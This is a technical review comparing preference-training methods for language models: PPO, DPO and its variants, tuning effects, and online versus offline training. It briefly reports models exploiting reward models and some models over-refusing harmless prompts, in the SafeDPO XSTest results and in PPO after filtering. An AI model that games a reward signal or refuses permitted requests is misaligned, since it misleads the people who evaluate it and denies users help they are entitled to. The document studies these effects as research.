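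Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe added another 9 points, and removing those in which both were safe added 15 more. This left only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response in DPO's training data.

For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses and replaced the dataset's responses with new ones that the model generated during training. By the second round, 99.7% of its responses were safe. PPO had reached 99.5% starting from the original Alpaca model and using the unfiltered pairs. Training on new responses therefore seems to explain most of PPO's advantage in safety, since DPO matched PPO once it trained on them too.

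### The gap in helpfulness

The repaired DPO models were safe but not very helpful. Fully filtered DPO scored −2.86 for helpfulness and iterative DPO scored −2.96, both slightly below the SFT model they were meant to improve on. PPO scored +1.69. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 1, where PPO scored +0.66 and both forms of DPO scored about −2.7. They present the gap as a difference between the algorithms.

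For offline DPO, however, the filtering explains much of the gap. The model that scored −2.86 had never seen a comparison between two safe responses, whereas the PPO model had the benefit of all of them. With only the doubly unsafe pairs removed, DPO scored +2.46, higher than PPO on the full data, although a fifth of its responses were unsafe. An appendix to the paper reports PPO on the filtered data as well, which allows a fairer comparison:

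| Pairs used | Safe, DPO | Safe, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | 99.5% | −1.62 | +1.69 |
| Without doubly unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 92.6% | +2.46 | +5.88 |
| Without doubly safe pairs either | 95.8% | 94.9% | −2.86 | −8.04 |

On the fully filtered pairs, DPO beat PPO on both measures. PPO's helpfulness collapsed because its reward model had learned only about safety, and the policy often refused to answer. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe lowered PPO's helpfulness by 13.9 points, about four times its lead over DPO on the full data. Which algorithm does better therefore depends strongly on the data, so any single ranking of PPO and DPO is misleading. The comparison isn't perfect, since the DPO runs started from the model with extra SFT, while the PPO run on all the pairs did not.

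Iterative DPO, like PPO, learned from fresh responses and a learned reward model, but it still ended 4.65 points less helpful than PPO. That makes this gap harder to attribute to differences in training data. Some of it could come from the reward model or from having only four rounds, but of all the safety results, this one best supports the claim that the update rule itself matters.

### The dataset's own models as judges

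All these scores come from two models that Dai and colleagues trained on their own crowdworkers' labels. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model scores harm, and it was trained on both comparisons between responses and safe or unsafe labels, so that a score above zero means unsafe. When trained on all three rounds of data, the cost model classified 85.8% of test responses correctly, and the reward model picked the more helpful response in 74% of pairs. These models are not accurate enough to make the difference between 99.5% and 99.9% safe meaningful.

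A more serious problem is that the judges' scores may be biased towards PPO. Xu and colleagues did not train against the judges, but PPO's reward model was trained on the same crowdworkers' labels and may make the same mistakes. PPO trains the model to produce responses that its reward model scores highly, so the model could learn to produce responses that the judges also overrate.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed how large such an effect can be in *SafeDPO*, which compared their own version of DPO with Safe RLHF, the PPO-based method of Dai and colleagues. When the judges were almost identical to the models that Safe RLHF had trained against, Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and the DPO model scored 1.3. With the judges that cover all three rounds, the DPO model scored higher, at 4.6 against 4.2.

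It is also unclear what the helpfulness score measures. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. They told their human raters to count instructions as helpful, since those answer the question. In the SafeRLHF data, a response that suggests calmer ways to handle frustration is often labeled helpful instead. PPO's +1.69 may therefore mean that it declined harmful requests in a fuller and kinder way, which is useful but is little evidence of how well the model handles ordinary questions.

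Results from an outside safety classifier confirm that plain DPO can leave a model unsafe. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) used DPO to train Mistral 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the same group, always treating the safer response as the preferred one. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rated only 45.2% of the model's responses to 500 harmful instructions as safe. A DPO variant that puts more weight on the first tokens of each response, where a refusal usually begins, reached 82.1%.

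### A response that the data never mention

Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to its loss function. They prove that any policy PPO could produce by optimizing perfectly against a reward model trained on a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset. They also show that some policies that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO could not produce this way.

The first part follows from DPO's derivation, since the optimal policy for a reward model fits the preference pairs exactly as well as the reward model does. So if PPO can reach a bad policy by exploiting an error in the reward model, that policy is also a solution for DPO.

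An example with three responses proves the second part. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The dataset has one pair, in which $y_1$ is chosen and $y_2$ rejected. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of $y_3$ does not appear in the loss, which is lowest when $\pi(y_2)$ is zero, however the policy divides the rest between $y_1$ and $y_3$. A policy that gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ a probability of 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though nobody has judged $y_3$. PPO cannot reach this solution because its optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

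The problem occurs even when $y_2$ keeps a nonzero probability. With β = 0.1, the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.10, 0.01, 0.89) both give a loss of 0.585, because $y_1$ is ten times as likely as $y_2$ in each. Replacing DPO with IPO wouldn't help, since IPO's target also depends only on the ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s.

PPO's immunity in this example depends on $y_3$ having a reference probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, which makes the two sets of policies the same. For any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, a reward function equal to β times the policy's log-ratio fits the pairs equally well and has that policy as its optimum. A reward model that has never seen $y_3$ might overrate it too. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were 0.001 and β were 0.1, a reward 0.84 higher than that of $y_1$ would lead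 a perfectly optimized PPO policy to choose $y_3$ 90% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that training finds a perfect optimum, and it doesn't determine which of many equally good solutions a real training run will reach. In practice, PPO has the advantage of training on its own samples. If the policy starts to drift towards $y_3$, that response appears in the next batch, where the reward model scores it and the KL penalty counts against it. Offline DPO has no such correction, because $y_3$ is in none of its pairs. Theorists have since formalized how much coverage offline methods need to avoid this drift.

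Xu and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in training by running a toy experiment with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. The preference data covered only some of the responses to each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

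The paper does not include the same measurement on a full-sized language model, so the evidence there is indirect. On APPS, a set of programming problems, DPO's pass rate was 0.24% when it started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and 12.8% when it started from a version fine-tuned on the task. PPO's pass rates from the same two starting points were 13.8% and 15.1%. DPO depended far more than PPO did on starting from a model close to the data. The theory predicts this, but ordinary training instability could also produce it.

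### Dialogue and code

PPO also did better than DPO on HH-RLHF, again with Llama 2 7B. On an outside reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. In a GPT-4 evaluation on 100 prompts, PPO won 42 and DPO won 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Human raters favoured PPO over DPO by 45% to 29%, but over iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%. The Allen Institute's benchmarks had put PPO just 0.1 points ahead of DPO on the same dataset.

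The data mattered about as much as the algorithm here. When Xu and colleagues trained on only a single helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF, PPO's score fell to 0.602, slightly below DPO's on the full set.

The largest gaps were in code generation. CodeContest is a set of programming competition problems. For each problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, discards those that fail the public tests and submits ten for hidden tests. With the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, beating the previous best of 16.4% from DeepMind's AlphaCode. The SFT model solved 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. After one pass over the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code.

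These results are weaker evidence about preference training than they look. PPO learned from test results rather than from preference data or a reward model. It earned 10 points for a program that passed every test and nothing otherwise, a signal that is nearly perfect and hard to exploit. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, which the model hadn't written. Iterative DPO used the model's own programs and the same tests as PPO, so its failure is more informative. On APPS it scored below the SFT model at all three model sizes. PPO scored slightly below SFT with 7 billion parameters and clearly above it with 34 billion.

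### How much depends on the version of PPO

Xu and colleagues did not get these results with an ordinary implementation of PPO. They made three changes to it and measured the effect of adding each one:

| Version | HH-RLHF, reward | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContest, solved within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, for comparison | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
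| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Normalizing the advantages rescales them within each batch to a standard size, so the scale of the reward doesn't determine how far the policy moves. Larger batches, of 512 responses by default, average out more of the noise. This probably matters most on hard problems, where a small batch may contain few correct programs. The last change makes the reference model a running average of the policy's weights, so it slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves instead of keeping it close to the SFT model.

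On the introductory APPS problems, the three changes together raised PPO's score by 26.4 percentage points to 44.4%, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. The gap between the two versions of PPO was more than twice the 10.2-point gap between the finished version and DPO. A researcher who tried only plain PPO would have concluded that DPO was better by 16 points. Papers often report such setup details in an appendix or not at all, so a comparison labelled "PPO against DPO" may reflect how carefully someone set up PPO.

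In dialogue, the three changes added only 0.012 to plain PPO's score of 0.706. Xu and colleagues searched for the best batch size for DPO and tried a few values of β on HH-RLHF and APPS, but they put much more work into tuning PPO, which may explain some of its lead.

### Later results on the same data

These experiments date from 2024 and used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Code Llama, so their absolute scores are long out of date. The main follow-up on the safety data, by Kim and colleagues, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their method, SafeDPO, swaps the labels when the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe. This produces almost the same pairs as Xu and colleagues' merging rule would if it also dropped those pairs. SafeDPO also adds a margin to the loss, which pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart.

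The dataset's own judges rated 96.9% of responses safe for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with SafeDPO, compared with 89.0% for the PPO-based Safe RLHF. Human raters found almost no difference. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's safe, and about half of each model's responses helpful. The choice of labels had a much greater effect. DPO had a safety rate of 37.6% when trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 75.7% when trained on the harmlessness labels.

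On XSTest, SafeDPO was safer than Safe RLHF but refused more harmless prompts. It gave no unsafe responses to the harmful prompts, while 84.5% of Safe RLHF's responses to them were safe. However, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. The main tests drew their questions from the same dataset as the training pairs, so they don't show whether the safety carries over to other kinds of harm.

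The version of PPO may have determined the result of this comparison too. Kim and colleagues used the official Safe RLHF code but cut the batch size to 8 so that training would fit in memory. If that was the whole batch, it was an eighth of the size that Xu and colleagues had found too small. Over three random seeds, Safe RLHF's helpfulness score varied about five times as much as SafeDPO's, which suggests that its training was less stable. Its policy training took about nine hours, compared with 23 minutes for SafeDPO.

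Newer work has mostly refined DPO instead of returning to PPO. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does, but replaces its loss with one that gives more weight to pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. It reports gains in both safety and helpfulness over SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, on models of 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Its main results still rely on the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues trained.

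## Comparing the loss functions of DPO and its variants

SafeDPO and BSO are two of dozens of changes to DPO's loss, and most of these variants were introduced with evidence that they outperform DPO. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reported one of the largest leads over DPO, up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. In Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 500 technical requests with those of an older GPT-4. But researchers who introduce a loss have more reason to tune it than its rivals. Three larger studies have since compared many losses on the same data.

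### Eight losses in one pipeline

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compares eight losses in the same two-stage setup, SFT followed by offline training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Most runs used UltraFeedback pairs and Llama 3 models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Some used an easier task, TL;DR, which is to summarize Reddit posts.

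In the formulas below, $h_c$ and $h_r$ are again the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. SimPO replaces them with $a$, the average log-probability per token. ORPO and a similar loss called ASFT use $o = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the response, where $p = e^a$. The second-to-last column gives the share of the 3B model's 500 summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a reference summary. The last column gives the 8B model's win rate on Arena-Hard.

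| Loss | Formula | TL;DR, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(h_c-h_r))$ | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | $(h_c-h_r-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a_c-a_r)-\gamma)$ | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(o_c-o_r))$ | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta h_c)+\sigma(\beta h_r)$ | 92.6% | 17.3% |
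| NCA | $-\log\sigma(\beta h_c)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_c)-\frac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_r)$ | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(h_c-h_r)+(h_c-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2+(h_r+\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | $-\log\sigma(\beta o_c)-\log\sigma(-\beta o_r)$ | 87.2% | 13.5% |

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The other four have pointwise terms, which push the chosen response's score up towards one target and the rejected response's score down towards another. One of these four, Cal-DPO, adds two pointwise terms to DPO's pairwise term.

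On the summaries, the loss hardly mattered. With 500 examples, each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so only ASFT is distinguishable from the rest, and only barely. On Arena-Hard with the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss, by 4.9 points on average. Even so, ASFT, the worst loss, improved on SFT by more than half as much as SimPO did.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the split against all 70 ways of dividing eight losses into two groups of four. The actual grouping gave p = 0.014, or one in 70, the smallest value this test can produce. This would be weak evidence if they had noticed the grouping only after seeing the scores, but the same clean separation appeared with Mistral 7B and on maths problems with the 14B Qwen 2.5. Results were mixed with the 3B Llama, and the separation was weak with the 7B Qwen.

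The researchers tuned each loss unusually thoroughly, trying at least six values of β and, in most cases, three or four learning rates, which set the size of each update. The best β for the 8B model ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1.0 for SimPO, so using the same β for every loss would have made some of them perform much worse. However, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO at 8B, and DPO did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might have improved DPO further.

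### What held ORPO back

Gorbatovski and colleagues also split ORPO's single training stage into SFT followed by training on the preference term alone, using an 8B Llama model and UltraFeedback for both stages. The split raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

ORPO had a win rate of only 13.4% when it started from the SFT model but kept its imitation term, so the separate SFT stage doesn't explain this gain by itself. The problem seems to have been imitating the chosen responses while also learning to prefer them.

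ORPO's original formula has no β, and adding and tuning one gained it another 3.5 points in the main 8B experiments. Tuning β helped ASFT far more, raising its win rate on the summaries from about 44% at β = 1 to 87%, a gain of 43.4 points. With its original formula, ASFT would have looked like a failure on a task where all eight losses do well.

The amount of SFT data mattered little beyond a low threshold. Models trained with each of the eight losses reached at least 95% of their full performance with about a tenth of UltraChat, a dataset of roughly 208,000 example conversations.

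### Why pairwise losses might do better

A pairwise loss stays the same when both scores move by the same amount. ORPO's loss is pairwise and ASFT's is not, but they use the same log-odds score, so they are easy to compare. Suppose β = 1 and the chosen and rejected responses score 3 and 1. ORPO's loss is 0.13 and ASFT's is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, ORPO's loss stays at 0.13 while ASFT's drops to 0.63. ASFT therefore rewards the model for this shift, even though it doesn't further separate the better response from the worse.

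Responses to some prompts score higher overall than responses to others. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on removing these differences between prompts. On an easy task, the model has capacity to spare, so pointwise losses do as well as pairwise ones. On a very hard task, it has too little capacity to remove the differences at all, and both kinds of loss do equally badly. Pairwise losses should therefore do better only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Toy experiments with tiny neural networks, in which the researchers added such differences artificially, support this explanation.

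But this explanation fits almost any result. A tie can mean that the task was too easy or too hard, and the study has no independent measure of difficulty for predicting which to expect. The study also covers only offline training.

A more direct test on the maths problems used two further scoring formulas and, for each, changed only whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. With the 14B Qwen model, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% against 29.2% for one formula, and 28.4% against 27.5% for the other. This supports the paper's claim that pairwise losses are better. However, DPO, which is also pairwise but uses a different score, reached 32.8% on the same problems, 4.4 points above the pairwise loss with the worse formula. That gap is larger than the gap between pairwise and pointwise for either formula, which counts against the paper's other claim, that the choice of score is secondary.

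### Twenty variants on school maths

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared more losses with much less tuning. In about 240 runs, Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on pairs built from the models' own answers to GSM8K problems. The largest experiment ran DPO and 19 variants five times each at 1.5 billion parameters.

If all 20 losses were equally good, 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 62% chance of showing at least one false difference. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.26%.

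No variant beat DPO by that standard. ORPO came closest, at 53.9% accuracy compared with 49.8% for DPO (p = 0.013). A paper that tested only ORPO could have reported this as a significant improvement. SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, with a lower accuracy of 38.2%.

Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains, but the experiment was too small to show that. Scores varied by about 2 points between runs of the same loss. With five runs per loss, a variant would need a true lead of around 7 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the corrected threshold, so ORPO's 4-point lead may well be real. Li puts the detectable effect at 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but five runs per loss would detect an effect of that size only about a fifth of the time, even without the correction.

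It is also unclear why the reported accuracy varied between the five runs for all 20 losses. A bug fed the data to the model in the same order whatever the random seed, and Li reports that 12 of the losses ended training at exactly the same value in every run. Identical models should give identical answers under the test settings. Li later fixed the bug and retrained four of the preference losses and SFT three times each at 1.5B parameters, which left their ranking unchanged.

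### SimPO's settings

Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, which is not true of SimPO. For SimPO, Li used β = 0.1, the same as for DPO, with a margin γ of 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5, at least twenty times as high.

SimPO models the chosen response as having a 50% probability of being preferred when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. With the recommended settings, that gap is between 0.2 and 0.75. With Li's settings, it is 5, which would make each token of the chosen response about 150 times as probable, on average, as each token of the rejected one. Ordinary pairs have much smaller gaps, so the loss keeps pushing almost as hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly as on pairs that it ranks incorrectly.

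On maths data with a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best with β = 0.1 and SimPO with β = 20, the highest value they tried. Li's shared β thus happened to suit DPO but was far from what SimPO needed. SimPO's low score at 1.5B is therefore weak evidence about the loss itself.

### A ranking that reversed with model size

The most striking result in Li's study is that SimPO went from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B, while SFT did the opposite. The GSM8K scores look different, however, under a more lenient way of reading the answers:

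| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible scoring also looks for a number elsewhere in the response. Under flexible scoring, DPO comes first at 7B and SimPO falls to fourth of five. SimPO's rise is therefore due at least as much to how it formatted its answers as to how well it solved the problems. Li acknowledges that format contributed to the reversal but still recommends SimPO for models of this size.

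Format can greatly distort these scores. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. After SFT, it appeared to improve under strict scoring, rising to 18%, but its flexible score fell sharply to 44%.

SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B is also within the margin of error for a test of 1,319 problems. It effectively comes from one training run of each, because the seed bug made repeat runs identical and Li retrained only smaller models after fixing it.

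SFT falls from first to last under both scoring methods. But SFT trained the models on the dataset's worked solutions, whereas the preference losses trained them on their own answers. A 7B model that already solved three-quarters of the problems may have had little to learn from the worked solutions, so the reversal may be partly due to the data.

### Where the differences disappeared

For models with 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH (harder competition problems) and 0.47 on three general reasoning benchmarks. Li infers from this that the algorithm matters mainly on the task the model was trained for.

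Most of the 19.3-point gap comes from SimPO and its unsuitable β. Without SimPO, the gap is 8.9 points, between DPO and a version of GRPO that learned from new answers during training. The gap among the other offline preference losses (DPO, IPO and KTO) is only 3.2 points.

On the general benchmarks, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, and the untrained model averaged 59.3%. Training on school maths had no visible effect on these scores, so they are not evidence that the algorithms do equally well when training does change general abilities, as it did with the chat data in the Allen Institute's study.

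Li also ranks the factors by their effect on accuracy: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online over offline training, and 1 for the loss function. The last figure is hard to reconcile with ORPO's 4-point lead and SimPO's 11.5-point deficit. It also excludes the variants of GRPO, where computing the loss over whole responses instead of single tokens cut accuracy from 58.0% to 39.6%.

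Li never varied the preference data, so this ranking doesn't include data quality. The paper still advises developers to invest in better data instead of new losses, which may be good advice, but the experiments don't test it.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, looked beyond DPO's relatives. The team, mostly at Google, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tasks were TL;DR summaries and dialogue from HH-RLHF. A 7B Gemma model then judged each trained model's responses to 200 prompts against those of the SFT model:

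| Algorithm | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |

REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement learning method, and actor-critic is a relative of PPO that also trains a value network.

PPO performed much worse than DPO here, although it had won both the Allen Institute's and the Tsinghua comparisons. One likely reason is that Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, so PPO no longer had the advantage of fresher responses.

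The version of PPO probably mattered too. Spangher and colleagues gave each algorithm the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings. For PPO, these were the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The search left out batch size and advantage normalization, two of the changes that had made PPO work well on programming problems. An equal budget is fair for a developer who wants to get something working quickly, but it disadvantages algorithms with more settings to tune.

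Spangher and colleagues attribute PPO's mediocre results to its combination of clipping and a KL penalty. But GRPO normally has both, and it did best on the summaries. PPO and the equally mediocre actor-critic method both use a value network, and GRPO does not. A poorly trained value network therefore seems a better explanation, though the study did not test it.

These rankings are also rough. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. PPO's 11-point deficit to DPO on the summaries would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, but not after correcting for the comparison of 17 algorithms. Its 17-point deficit to GRPO is harder to attribute to chance.

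The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the dataset. DPO won 69% of comparisons on both the summaries and HH-RLHF. Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently best algorithms, yet it matched DPO only on the summaries and won just 51% on HH-RLHF, no better than the SFT model it started from.

### How tuning changes a published lead

The effect of tuning is easiest to see where two studies trained the same model on the same data. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat and UltraFeedback and reported length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 21.5% for SimPO and 11.8% for IPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this with their own search over settings, SimPO reached 23.1% and IPO 24.5%. IPO's score more than doubled with no change to its formula or preference data, erasing SimPO's lead of almost 10 points, though other details of the two pipelines may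 differ.

Tuning didn't remove every difference. On Arena-Hard, SimPO still beat IPO with Mistral 7B, by 22.3% to 15.9%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. That gap between two pairwise losses is larger than the average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses with the 8B Llama. The word "blur" in the paper's title is fair for the summaries but exaggerated for harder chat tasks. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard did shrink, from as much as 7.5 points in the original SimPO paper to 2.5 with the 8B Llama, where the intervals overlap.

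*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., 2026) kept DPO's loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and β, across 16 combinations that a developer might plausibly try. With a 4B Qwen3 model, the best combination beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO's whole gain over SFT was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point.

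Good settings also failed to carry over to other models and datasets. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine combinations of settings at five model sizes. On chat benchmarks, the rankings agreed between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and among the 4B, 8B and 14B models, but tended to reverse between the two groups. All the runs used the same loss. A comparison like Li's, which uses one setting per loss at every size, could therefore show a reversal between algorithms even if they would perform equally well when tuned.

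Changing the data had a similar effect. The best of the nine combinations for one preference dataset was the worst for UltraFeedback at both 8B and 14B, judged on all eleven benchmarks together. This adds to the doubt about the Allen Institute's use of one DPO setting for all fourteen datasets. Mahadik and colleagues trained only one model per combination and compared only two datasets, so it isn't clear how common such reversals are.

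Some researchers have responded by designing losses that need less tuning. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why SimPO's β and γ are hard to set and replaces them with a single value computed from the data. It too reports better results than existing methods, but this claim needs the same test against well-tuned baselines.

Together, these studies justify scepticism when a paper reports that a loss beats DPO by a few points, especially if the same paper introduced that loss. However, pairwise losses have a modest but repeated advantage over pointwise ones on harder tasks. A badly chosen β can lower performance by more than either kind of loss raises it.

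### Almost no safety measurements

None of the three large comparisons reports a separate safety score. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured chat quality, summaries and maths, and Li measured maths and general reasoning. Spangher and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, which includes judgements of harmlessness, but reported only one overall win rate for that dataset. A model that became more helpful by refusing fewer harmful requests could have scored well.

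Similar chat quality is weak evidence of similar safety. When trained on the Chatbot Arena votes, PPO and DPO models differed widely in safety but little on average elsewhere. Most comparisons of DPO variants neglect safety, but *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) applied DPO, IPO, KTO, NCA and several other losses to a dataset of safe and unsafe responses.

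## Training on the model's own responses or on a fixed dataset

The comparisons of DPO variants mostly kept the responses fixed and changed the loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the loss fixed and trained one model on older or fresher responses. They also trained that model with GRPO, so their results allow a comparison between the effect of fresher responses and the effect of a different algorithm.

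### One model, older and fresher responses

Each run used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one to generate responses and one to be trained on them. After every $s$ updates, the researchers replaced the generating copy with the current trained model. Online training has $s = 1$, and the semi-online runs used $s = 5$, 10 or 100. In offline DPO the generating copy never changed, so every response came from the starting model. This is a stronger baseline than ordinary offline DPO, which often trains on other models' responses.

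The maths runs used problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and a program checked the final answers. DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response to each problem. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene, scored the responses. DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. GRPO trained on all the responses in both settings.

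| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

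The maths and chat columns come from separate runs, and GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 and 3.2 points on the maths tests and by 23.4 and 12.2 points on the chat tests. Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other in maths. In chat, GRPO won Arena-Hard and online DPO won the other benchmark, but online DPO also won Arena-Hard, by 60.1 to 55.0, when the judge was an older version of GPT-4. Offline DPO was the weakest trained model on every benchmark with either judge.

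In maths, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. In chat, an interval of 100 made training unstable, but intervals of 5 and 10 gave most of the benefit. Semi-online training is also easier to run, because the copy of the model that writes responses can produce many in parallel while the other copy trains.

Part of online DPO's lead may come from updates to the reference model. In some runs, the researchers updated it along with the copy that writes responses, which loosens the KL constraint. They didn't do this for offline DPO. Without these updates, online DPO in maths was more likely to collapse into very short responses. The reported errors also come from repeated answers by one trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. The chat gap is probably too large for that to matter, but the gap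 of less than a point between DPO and GRPO in maths is not evidence of a difference.

Changes to the loss made little difference. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no clear gain from averaging DPO's loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response, adding an imitation term, or combining the DPO and GRPO losses. Changing the prompts and the source of the reward had a far larger effect. The model's Math500 score was 47.4 before online DPO, 35.0 after training on the chat prompts, and 58.7 after training on the maths problems. Training on both at once gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

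### When fresh responses help

The advantage of online training depends on how often the starting model already gives good responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems, artificial language tasks and two chat datasets. On-policy sampling helped most when the starting model rarely produced the responses that the reward favours. In those cases, each round of sampling moved the model a little closer to them. When the starting model often produced such responses, offline imitation of good examples could work well.

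They also found a separate benefit from pushing down the probability of bad responses, which DPO and PPO do but plain imitation does not. This adds to the benefit of training on the model's own responses. Offline DPO lacks that benefit, which may be why it improves so much when developers run it online.

Good responses can also be too rare for sampling to find. In Li's experiments on school maths, online GRPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat every offline method. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems to give GRPO correct answers to reinforce.

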